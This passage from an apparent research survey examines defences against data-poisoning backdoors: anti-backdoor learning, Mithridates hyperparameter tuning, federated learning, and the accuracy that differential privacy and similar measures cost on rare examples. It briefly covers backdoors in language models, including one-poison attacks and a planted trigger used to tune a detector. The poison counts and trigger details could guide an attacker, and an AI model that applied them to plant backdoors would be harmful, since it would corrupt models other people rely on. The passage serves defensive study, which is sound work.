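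Many developers now end pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality data. This changes where any poison falls in training, as well as the clean training that follows it. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in such a phase, and no study from 2026 appears to have varied the schedule while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

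## Incidental resistance, tuned resistance and deliberate defence

A trainer who knows that a setting slows the learning of triggers can choose it for that reason as well as for accuracy or privacy. The trainer can also add a training step whose only purpose is to stop backdoors. These cases differ in what the trainer gives up for the protection and in whether the protection will remain after the next change to the training setup.

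### Three definitions

Resistance is *incidental* if the trainer would have made the same choice in a world without backdoors. It is *tuned* if it comes from an ordinary setting, one that the training procedure offers anyway, and the trainer picked its value because it slows the learning of triggers. A *deliberate defence*, from here on, is a step added to training that has no other purpose there. (Earlier sections used the term more broadly, for any change made to stop backdoors.)

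The definitions depend on why a trainer chose a setting, so two projects can use the same learning rate and produce the same model, yet one has incidental resistance and the other has tuned resistance. Incidental resistance involves no extra loss of accuracy, because the trainer would have accepted any loss anyway, but it can disappear unnoticed when someone changes the recipe to improve accuracy. Tuned resistance can reduce accuracy, and the loss is measured against the recipe the trainer would otherwise have used.

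Some cases are harder to classify:

- **CutMix switched on for accuracy and kept for security.** The resistance is incidental at first. Suppose CutMix gives 95% accuracy and a new augmentation method gives 96%. If the trainer keeps CutMix because of backdoors, the resistance becomes tuned and costs one point of accuracy, although the model is the same as before.
- **DP-SGD required by a privacy rule.** A hospital that has to use DP-SGD gets incidental resistance, even if it loses a lot of accuracy. If the rule fixes only ε and δ, the hospital can still choose the clipping norm, and lowering it to slow triggers gives tuned resistance. A company with no privacy obligations that adds DP-SGD only to stop backdoors has a deliberate defence.
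- **Early stopping tuned on planted triggers.** The trainer adds a known trigger to a copy of the data, notes when a test model learns it, and trains the real model for fewer epochs. Planting the trigger has no purpose except to study backdoors, but it happens only in the test runs. The final run differs from normal training only in its length, so the resistance is tuned. If the trainer planted the trigger in the real training data and stopped as soon as the model responded to it, that would be a deliberate defence.

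### Anti-backdoor learning as a contrast

Anti-backdoor learning, the method Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, is clearly a deliberate defence. It relies on the faster learning of poisoned examples described earlier. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces each example's ordinary loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

where γ is 0.5. When an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. When the loss drops below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. This keeps the loss on most clean examples near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned examples falls too fast for the correction to hold it there.

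The trainer then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. For the remaining 80 epochs, training minimizes

(average loss on the other 99%) − (average loss on the isolated 1%)

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated examples. If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images, at least 4,500 of them remain in the other group and continue to train the network on the trigger. Unlearning can still outweigh this training because each group is averaged separately, which gives each isolated image a weight of 1/500 and each of the others a weight of 1/49,500. If all 500 isolated images are poisoned, their total weight is 1, while the 4,500 remaining poisoned images have a total weight of about 0.09.

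Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 97.73% to 7.69%. Attack success remained higher for a picture blended over the whole image (16.23%) and for a composite attack (29.81%). With half of the training data poisoned, attack success was between 5% and 27% for the four attacks tested. With 70% poisoned, it was still 5% for the patch trigger, but 62% for the blended picture and 69% for a trigger that varies from image to image.

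When the data contains no poison, the method unlearns 500 harmless images. Clean accuracy then fell from 89.12% to 88.41% on CIFAR-10 and by about 1.5 points on two other data sets. Li and colleagues trained the defended models with crops, flips and cutout, but used no augmentation for the undefended models because it weakens backdoors. Augmentation normally raises accuracy, so it may have hidden part of the loss. Some of the protection reported for the deliberate defence may also have come from this ordinary training setting.

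A defence that looks for quickly learned examples has more trouble with weak attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a method that adds a branch to the network to absorb the backdoor so that the main network doesn't learn it. Attack success fell to nearly zero in most tests. But at a poisoning rate of 1%, clean accuracy was lower for two simple attacks, because the weak backdoors were hard to tell apart from harmless patterns that are easy to learn.

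Tuned settings could make this problem worse. If they slow trigger learning without preventing it, the poisoned examples stand out less, and a method that isolates quickly learned examples may miss them. None of these experiments tests tuned settings together with such a method.

### Mithridates: tuning on a planted trigger

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that most engineers won't adopt deliberate defences. Anti-backdoor learning requires new training code and three new settings: the loss threshold, the share of examples to isolate and the length of the first stage. Another defence they list slows training by a factor of 3 to 12, and a third needs 1,000 models.

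Their alternative, Mithridates, uses *hyperparameter search*, which many engineers already run. Hyperparameters are the settings a trainer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Search software trains many models with different hyperparameters and keeps the settings that give the best accuracy. Mithridates adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal.

The trainer doesn't know what trigger an attacker will use, so Mithridates plants one that is very easy to learn. It covers 5% of the input with a random pattern and gives the poisoned examples a randomly chosen label. On CIFAR-10, the pattern replaces about 154 of the 3,072 numbers in an image, a band about five rows deep in a single colour channel. The trainer first checks that a model trained without the planted examples doesn't already respond to the pattern.

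The method has two searches, each followed by a measurement:

1. Search for settings that give high clean accuracy, without planting anything.
2. Plant the trigger at various rates and find the resistance point for those settings.
3. Plant the trigger at twice that rate and search for settings that keep clean accuracy high and the trigger's success low.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

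If the rate in step 3 were below the resistance point, the model wouldn't learn the trigger anyway, so the search would have nothing to improve. At a very high rate, only settings that badly damage accuracy could keep the model from learning the trigger.

Some search tools can handle two goals at once. They return a range of settings for which neither goal can improve without harm to the other, and the engineer picks one. For tools that accept only one goal, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov combine the two into a score to maximize:

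α × (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) × (success of the planted trigger)

The engineer sets α by deciding how much clean accuracy, Δ, they would give up for a reduction of Δ* in the trigger's success. The two changes balance when αΔ = (1 − α)Δ*, which gives

α = Δ* / (Δ + Δ*)

An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to zero should set α to 100/103, or about 0.97. A lower α gives more weight to resistance.

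The search covered the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, momentum, weight decay and learning-rate schedule. It also included label noise, gradient noise and clipping of each batch's total gradient, which takes much less computation than the per-example clipping in DP-SGD. These last three are a borderline case of tuned resistance, because many training frameworks include them but some trainers would use them only because of the threat of backdoors.

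The procedure involved training about 500 models per task. Each CIFAR-10 model took 8 to 10 minutes, so the full set took roughly eight hours on nine graphics cards. ImageNet models took almost three hours each, so the same number would take about a week, though the experimenters saved time by stopping unpromising runs early. Training the final model requires no planted data or new training code.

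An attacker may already have poisoned the training data when the search begins. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between the planted trigger and other triggers, but poison can influence which settings a search selects. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) points this out for attacks that lower accuracy. A later version of that work, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), found that penalties on large weights dampened such attacks when the trainer chose the settings with a small trusted data set. Neither paper studied backdoors, but a trainer using Mithridates has the same reason to keep some trusted data for comparing settings.

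### Results

The next table shows clean accuracy and the planted trigger's resistance point before and after tuning. The poison counts are calculated from the size of each training set. The CelebA task is to detect smiles in the celebrity photographs described earlier. RTE is a language task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Increase | Poison count |
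|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4 times | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9 times | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3 times | 3 → 16 |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5 times | 51 → 128 |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9 times | 10 → 39 |

On CIFAR-10, the model's error rate rose from 10.7% to 13.5%, an increase of about a quarter, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the loss of accuracy minor. The fivefold gain is also imprecise because it starts from only three images. If the true starting point were two images, the gain would be eightfold, and if it were four, the gain would be fourfold.

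They then tested the tuned settings on four other CIFAR-10 backdoors, which they had strengthened to work with less poison. The first changed a single pixel, and the second was Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The third moved and resized its pattern from image to image, and the fourth gave triggered images one of two labels, depending on their true class.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Increase | Poison count |
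|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 89.6% → 87.1% | 0.194% → 0.588% | 3.0 times | 97 → 294 |
| Clean-label | 89.8% → 86.3% | 0.018% → 0.066% | 3.7 times | 9 → 33 |
| Moving pattern | 89.2% → 86.1% | 0.256% → 0.776% | 3.0 times | 128 → 388 |
| Two labels | 89.3% → 86.0% | 0.053% → 0.143% | 2.7 times | 27 → 72 |

All four backdoors needed more poison than the planted trigger, both before and after tuning. Tuning raised the amount needed by less than it did for the planted trigger, but the increases show that the search did more than block one pattern.

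Much higher resistance is expensive. In another test on CIFAR-10, the search aimed for progressively higher resistance points:

| Clean accuracy | Planted trigger | Poison count | Single-pixel trigger | Poison count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 0.006% | 3 | 0.19% | 95 |
| 87.2% | 0.015% | 8 | 0.58% | 290 |
| 74.5% | 0.056% | 28 | 1.78% | 890 |
| 46.9% | 0.624% | 312 | 9.41% | 4,705 |

Raising the number of images needed for the model to learn the planted trigger about ninefold, from three to 28, lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42. An attacker who can contribute three images can probably contribute 28. Anti-backdoor learning defended against 5,000 patched images while lowering accuracy on clean data by less than a point, though it might miss an attack with only a few dozen.

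Searching over the network's design as well as the training settings may give a better trade-off. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also varied the network's layers, activation function and dropout in a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, the resistance point rose 6.9-fold, from 0.028% to 0.192%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In federated learning on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, tuning raised the number of participants an attacker had to control from four to nine and lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 67.4%.

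### Which settings matter

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used fANOVA to find out which settings had the most effect on CIFAR-10. The method estimates how much of the variation in a result each setting explains on its own, so a score of 0.05 means about 5% of the variation.

| Setting | Importance for clean accuracy | Importance for the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Label noise | 0.10 | 0.06 |
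| Batch size | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient noise | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Momentum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule | 0.01 | 0.01 |

They conclude that different settings matter for accuracy and for resistance. The optimizer fits this conclusion because it has the largest effect on accuracy but not on resistance. Label noise is an exception, since it ranks second for both.

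No single setting explains more than 7% of the variation in the planted trigger's success, and the settings' individual effects add up to only 37%. Most of the rest comes from combinations of settings. Searching over all the settings together therefore makes more sense than following advice about a single one, such as "change the momentum". The differences between settings that explain 5% and 7% are also too small to rank them reliably.

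The scores also depend on the range of values searched. Learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 2, and at the extremes a network may learn neither its main task nor the trigger. A setting can therefore appear to affect resistance because some of its values stop the network from learning anything. The scores also don't show whether raising a setting increases or reduces resistance.

Results from federated learning don't match this ranking. Momentum had the highest resistance score in Mithridates, but in the regression by Lachnit and Karame, the honest participants' momentum had no statistically significant effect. Weight decay scored only 0.01 in Mithridates but had a clear effect on how long backdoors lasted in the federated experiments. The two studies measure different things, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold in the other setting.

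An attacker can offset label noise by adding poison, as in the earlier calculation, but strong noise requires much more of it. If the trainer replaces 80% of the labels at random on a ten-class task, only about 28% of the poisoned images keep the attacker's label, so the attacker needs about 3.6 times as many. This increase is similar in size to the gains Mithridates achieved, so label noise could account for much of the benefit in recipes that use a lot of it.

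### Does resistance to an easy trigger carry over?

Mithridates measures resistance to one easy, planted trigger, while the trainer cares about triggers nobody has seen yet. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker who hides a trigger, or gives it a more complicated task, makes it harder to learn. Real backdoors therefore need more poison than the planted trigger, so its resistance point is a lower limit for all of them. Settings that raise this limit should also raise resistance to real backdoors.

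The last step of the argument doesn't follow from the others. On CIFAR-10, tuning raised the limit from 3 images to 16. If it really is a limit, it rules out attacks that used to work with fewer than 16 images. The single-pixel trigger already needed 97, so a limit of 16 implies nothing about it. Its resistance point did triple in the experiments, but that doesn't follow from the argument.

A recipe can also make one trigger harder to learn and another easier. In the experiments described earlier, adversarial training suppressed a dirty-label trigger on MNIST and strengthened a clean-label one. The Mithridates search used milder settings, and their benefit carried over in all four tests, each of which used CIFAR-10.

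Both groups of settings raised the resistance point for both triggers, but the size of the gain was less consistent. The settings with 87.2% clean accuracy raised it by a factor of 2.5 for the planted trigger and 3 for the single pixel. The most extreme settings raised it by factors of 104 and 49.5, respectively.

An attacker could also go below the supposed limit with a trigger larger than 5% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such attacks pointless because an *adversarial patch*, a pattern computed to make a normal model misclassify any image it is pasted on, can achieve the same result without poisoning the training data. These patches typically cover 2% to 10% of the image.

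This reply works best when the attacker has access to the model or a similar one, which they usually need to compute the patch. A poisoner only needs to contribute data. The difference is one of degree, because some patches work on models their designers never saw. The attacker also has less control over how an adversarial patch looks, whereas a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a particular hat. If a trainer makes a model robust to adversarial patches, large backdoor triggers become useful to attackers again.

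Area is also an incomplete measure of a trigger's size. In the ridge example, the relevant measure was τ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By that measure, a pattern spread over the whole image is as large as one covering 5% of it if each change is about 22% as big. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker who wants to hide such a pattern has to keep it faint, which weakens it. They are right, but how strong the pattern can be then depends on how closely anyone inspects the data.

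The argument also leaves out attackers who know the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude two kinds of trigger as different threats: those computed from a model's features, and patterns that models already respond to without poison. The ClipBKD attack on clipped training showed that this is a large exclusion. An attacker who learned the tuned settings could train models with them and look for the trigger that needs the least poison. The Mithridates experiments don't include such an attack.

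Theory gives another reason to doubt a fixed lower limit on the number of poisoned examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies backdoors that need only one poisoned example, and cites experiments in which one poisoned document planted a backdoor in a model that retrieves documents. In the ridge example, a single poisoned point can also plant a backdoor if the trigger is large enough. With 50,000 training points and a penalty of 0.01, the model learns half of the backdoor from one poisoned point when the trigger size τ is about 22.

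### Percentages and poison counts

Mithridates reports resistance as a percentage of the training data, but the near-constant poison counts for language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples may matter more. The two measures can rank tasks differently. Before tuning, ImageNet has the lowest resistance point, at 0.004%, and RTE has the highest, at 0.402%, but these percentages correspond to 51 poisoned examples for ImageNet and only 10 for RTE.

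Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that more complex tasks trained from scratch, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are easier to poison than Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. By count, this holds for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, which needed about as many poisoned images as CelebA and more than Fashion-MNIST. (The paper's text also gives Fashion-MNIST a resistance point of 0.27%, which conflicts with the 0.035% in its results.)

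Comparing percentages can also exaggerate the difference between attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's planted trigger needs 3 poisoned images, and a 2023 attack by Hayase and Oh needs about 8. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the 2023 attack as an order of magnitude weaker because they compare 0.006% of the full CIFAR-10 data set with 0.08% of a two-class version, which has only 10,000 training images.

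It is risky to measure the resistance point as a percentage of a small data set and apply it to a larger one. With a resistance point of 0.032%, a trainer with 5 million images might feel safe from anyone who can poison fewer than 1,600. But if the attack depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their percentage, the true threshold could still be close to 16. Limiting how much each contributor can add would reduce the number of images an attacker could poison. Adding trusted data, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also recommend, lowers the attacker's percentage but not necessarily the chance of success.

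The relative gains are safer to use than the percentages, because a fivefold rise on the same data set is fivefold in either unit. The experiments don't test whether the same settings would give a fivefold rise on a larger data set.

### Work since Mithridates

The closest follow-up to Mithridates is Lachnit and Karame's 2025 study of federated learning. They point out that Mithridates assumes an attacker who trains with the same settings as everyone else and can't respond to the trainer's choices. Attackers in federated learning can respond, so the search has to account for their responses.

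Lachnit and Karame tested 24 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs, each against attackers using settings chosen to maximize their success. Lachnit and Karame repeated the tests for four attacks, with and without other defences, and looked for a combination that worked well throughout. This search produced the recommended recipe described earlier.

Lachnit and Karame's search dealt with adaptive attackers, but they tuned the recipe on the same four attacks they used to report its benefits, whereas Mithridates tuned on a planted trigger and then tested other backdoors. Lachnit and Karame did find that a fifth attack and a simple label-flipping attack responded to individual settings in a similar way to those four.

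Using a single recipe for all attacks and defences also sacrifices some performance. Tuning specifically for training without any other defence cut average attack success by a further 5.4 points and raised clean accuracy by 16.3 points compared with the general recipe. All the experiments used image classifiers, and the researchers warn that settings may behave differently in other kinds of model.

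*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) applies tuning to a related problem, attacks on the inputs of a finished model. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses planted triggers to tune a detector for backdoors in language models. The user makes several copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes some on clean data and plants a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in the others. The user then chooses the detector settings that find the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean copies. This method tunes a deliberate defence instead of ordinary training settings, an extension that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left to future work.

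No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the Mithridates search on a large language model. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be far too expensive. A search over fine-tuning settings would be more practical, since each run is much shorter and a model may learn a planted trigger from only a few dozen examples.

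## The accuracy lost on rare examples

On CIFAR-10, the Mithridates settings raised the amount of poison an attacker needs about fivefold and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. That loss is an average over all the test images, so accuracy on a small group of them could have fallen much more.

The figures below are invented. A test set has 10,000 images, and 5% of them belong to a rare group.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra errors |
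|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 common images | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 500 rare images | 80% | 40% | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 94.25% | 92.25% | 200 |

A trainer who reads only the last row can't tell this two-point fall from a two-point fall in every group. A fall in a smaller group is even easier to miss. If the rare images made up 0.5% of the test set, their accuracy could drop from 80% to zero and the average would fall by only 0.4 points.

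### Poisoned examples as outliers

One reason to expect the accuracy loss to fall on rare images is that a model learns both backdoors and legitimate rare cases from small, unusual parts of its training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat poisoned examples as outliers, and a setting that makes the model ignore these outliers will tend to make it ignore legitimate rare cases too. In the earlier example, the ridge penalty shrank a one-pixel trigger and an equally rare clean feature by the same proportion.

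One experiment tested this idea by removing 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10's training set, which left 500, and repeating the search for training settings that resist backdoors. The settings it found lowered accuracy on cats. The paper shows the drop in a chart without stating its size, so the result supports the direction of the effect but is little evidence of how large it usually is. The experiment also covers only one class, and cats are easy to confuse with dogs, so some of the loss may come from the class being difficult rather than rare. Running the same settings on all 5,000 cat images would separate the two explanations.

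The drop in average accuracy also depends on the composition of the test set. The 500 cats are about 1.1% of the reduced training set, but cats make up 10% of the standard test set. A 40-point fall in accuracy on cats would lower average accuracy by 4 points on the standard test set, but by only 0.4 points on a test set with the same class proportions as the reduced training set.

### How much accuracy depends on rare examples

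If rare training examples contributed little to accuracy, ignoring them would be cheap. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured their contribution. They define how far a model memorizes a training example as the difference between two probabilities:

Pr[ correct label, trained with the example ] − Pr[ correct label, trained without it ]

An example's memorization score is the difference between how often models label it correctly when trained with it and when trained without it. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because a model can learn to label it from the other photographs of bees. An odd or mislabelled photograph can score close to 1. The *influence* of a training example on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so Feldman and Zhang trained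 thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared the networks whose subset included an example with those whose subset didn't.

On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang then deleted the training images in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained again:

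| Test images | All training data | Influential images deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 affected images | 72.14% | 45.38% |

These results are close to the invented example. Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Accuracy fell by 27 points on 9% of the test images and by only about 0.2 points on the other 91%.

CIFAR-100 probably exaggerates the effect, because it contains many near-duplicate photographs. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, though more than 80% of the pairs were below that level. On ImageNet, the affected images made up 2.9% of the test set. About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

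Deleting an example is also more drastic than training with a setting that makes it harder to memorize. The experiment measures how much accuracy memorized examples add, and a particular setting may lose only part of that accuracy. Feldman and Zhang still expect any technique that limits memorization to do the most harm to underrepresented groups, and they cite differential privacy, where researchers had already seen this effect.

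### The unequal cost of private training

In its most detailed experiment, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) cut the number of eights in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and compared accuracy on eights and twos. Ordinary training gave 97% accuracy on eights and 99% on twos, while DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 gave 77% and 98%. Eights are about a tenth of MNIST's test images, so their 20-point loss lowers average accuracy by about 2 points.

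Neither part of DP-SGD does this much damage alone. Accuracy on eights was 93% with only clipping and also 93% with only noise. A batch of 256 contains only two or three eights. In training without clipping or noise, their average gradient at first had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so the few eights could still move the weights. Clipping removes that extra length, and the noise then hides much of what remains. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned images also have long gradients before the network learns the trigger, so clipping weakens the influence of eights and poisoned images in the same way.

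More training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee. In every setting tested with ε below 10, accuracy on eights stayed at least 20 points below accuracy on twos.

The same paper found larger drops in accuracy for darker-skinned faces in gender classification, for tweets in African-American English and for the smaller classes in a set of wildlife photographs. Rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the private model still classified reptiles well, though they were relatively rare in that set. Xu and colleagues (2021) later found that even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy than others if its gradients are larger, for example because its data are more complex.

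### Has better private training closed the gap?

Private training has improved a lot since 2019. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 with larger models and more pretraining data. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost on rare examples.

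Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned large pretrained networks with DP-SGD. On ImageNet, their best private model reached 88.5% accuracy at ε = 8, only 1.4 points below the same network fine-tuned without privacy. They also trained models to find signs of disease in chest X-rays and compared AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, across patient groups defined by age, sex and race. Averaged over 20 training runs, the gaps between groups were about as large with privacy as without it. The differences varied more for small groups, and they warn that a group may need some minimum size for this result to hold.

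The result is encouraging for patients in those groups, but it is weaker evidence about rare cases in general. An X-ray of a patient from a small demographic group may show the same signs of disease as any other X-ray, so the model can learn them from all patients' X-rays. But the model has to learn an unusual form of a disease from the few images that show it.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested a 2023 claim by de Oliveira and colleagues that the extra unfairness from private training mostly disappears if the trainer tunes the settings for it instead of reusing settings tuned for ordinary training. They trained small networks on six data sets at ε = 5. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four data sets. Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six but narrowed the gap on only three,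 all of them tables of personal records. It did not significantly narrow the gap on CelebA, where the groups were people with and without glasses, or on MNIST with about 90% of the eights removed.

Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant that scales down all the gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. With tuned settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap compared with standard DP-SGD on the two image datasets, but on none of the other four datasets. They conclude that it is a reasonable alternative but not a reliable solution.

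Pretraining probably explains much of the disagreement, since a large pretrained network already has features for many rare cases and has less to learn from the private data. This could also help separate rare cases from triggers. Pretraining on clean photographs teaches a network about unusual trucks but not about an attacker's checkerboard, which the network still has to learn from the poisoned examples. An attacker could respond by choosing a trigger that pretraining covers, such as a particular hat. Neither group of researchers measured backdoors, so this benefit is only a possibility.

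### Triggers repeat and rare cases vary

The argument depends on a model learning triggers and rare cases in much the same way. But a trigger is usually identical in every poisoned example and often stands out visually, whereas 75 photographs of unusual trucks may differ in colour, angle and shape.

For ordinary settings, this difference makes matters worse, because repetition makes the trigger easier to learn. The ridge formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a penalty of 0.01, the model learns 50% of a one-pixel trigger that appears in 1% of examples. Suppose a legitimate group also makes up 1% of the data but comes in ten equally common forms, each with its own feature of the same size. Each feature then appears in 0.1% of examples, and the model learns only 9% of it. Real variants share some features, so the true figure would lie between 9% and 50%. In the Mithridates tests,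 the model also needed far more poisoned images to learn a pattern that moved and changed size than to learn a fixed one, although the two patterns may also have differed in area.

Differential privacy shows the problem most clearly. Suppose models trained without a rare photograph label a similar test image correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1, adding the photograph to the training data can raise this to at most about 27%, however useful the photograph is. Most of the affected test images in Feldman and Zhang's experiment depended on a single training image. The same guarantee places no useful limit on the combined effect of 75 patched images. By Feldman and Zhang's definition, a model with a working backdoor hardly memorizes any one patched image, because it would learn the same label from the other 74.

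Private training may not always block rare cases before triggers. The 2019 tweet experiment tested this by accident. To speed up training, the experimenters added an emoji, chosen by sentiment and dialect, to 90% of the tweets. Most of the 1,000 tweets in African-American English, which were mixed with 60,000 others, therefore carried a fixed symbol that predicted the correct label, much like a clean-label trigger. DP-SGD still reduced accuracy on them far more than on the others, so it can limit how well a model learns a rare pattern even when the pattern repeats exactly.

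A deliberate defence can also use repetition to detect triggers. Anti-backdoor learning isolates the examples whose loss falls fastest. Varied rare cases usually have a high loss for a long time, so the method should mostly not isolate them. It could still wrongly isolate examples with a legitimate feature that is both rare and identical each time, such as an official stamp on scanned documents. A method that relies on learning speed or repetition cannot tell the stamp from a trigger, because they differ only in whether the labels are correct. Resisting poison therefore conflicts with learning rare cases when the trainer relies on settings that slow the learning of everything rare, but a method that uses other differences between poisoned and legitimate examples could avoid much of the conflict.

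### Is augmentation an exception?

CutMix is the most promising ordinary training setting for weakening triggers without losing accuracy on rare examples. It weakened clean-label patches in Borgnia and colleagues' experiments, and it helps a network learn rare features in Oh and Yun's theory. But the clean accuracies in the experiments are averages over the test set, so they don't show what happened to rare examples. CutMix might also harm accuracy on rare examples that depend on a small detail, since the pasted rectangle can cover it.

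A direct test would compare a natural rare group and a trigger at the same number of examples. An experimenter could train on CIFAR-10 with n images of cats and n patched images labelled "bird", raise n from 50 to 5,000, and plot both accuracy on cats and attack success against n. A recipe that doubles the number of images needed for both has only made rare things harder to learn, while one that doubles only the number of patched images needed has made the trigger harder to learn without affecting cats. The recipes compared should have the same average accuracy, and CutMix would need separate tests with dirty-label and clean-label poison.

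Accuracy by class would still hide losses on rare cases within a class, such as unusual birds. Feldman and Zhang published their estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so anyone who tests a training recipe on those data sets can report accuracy on the affected test images along with attack success. Small groups need repeated runs or extra test images, because with 50 test images the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points.
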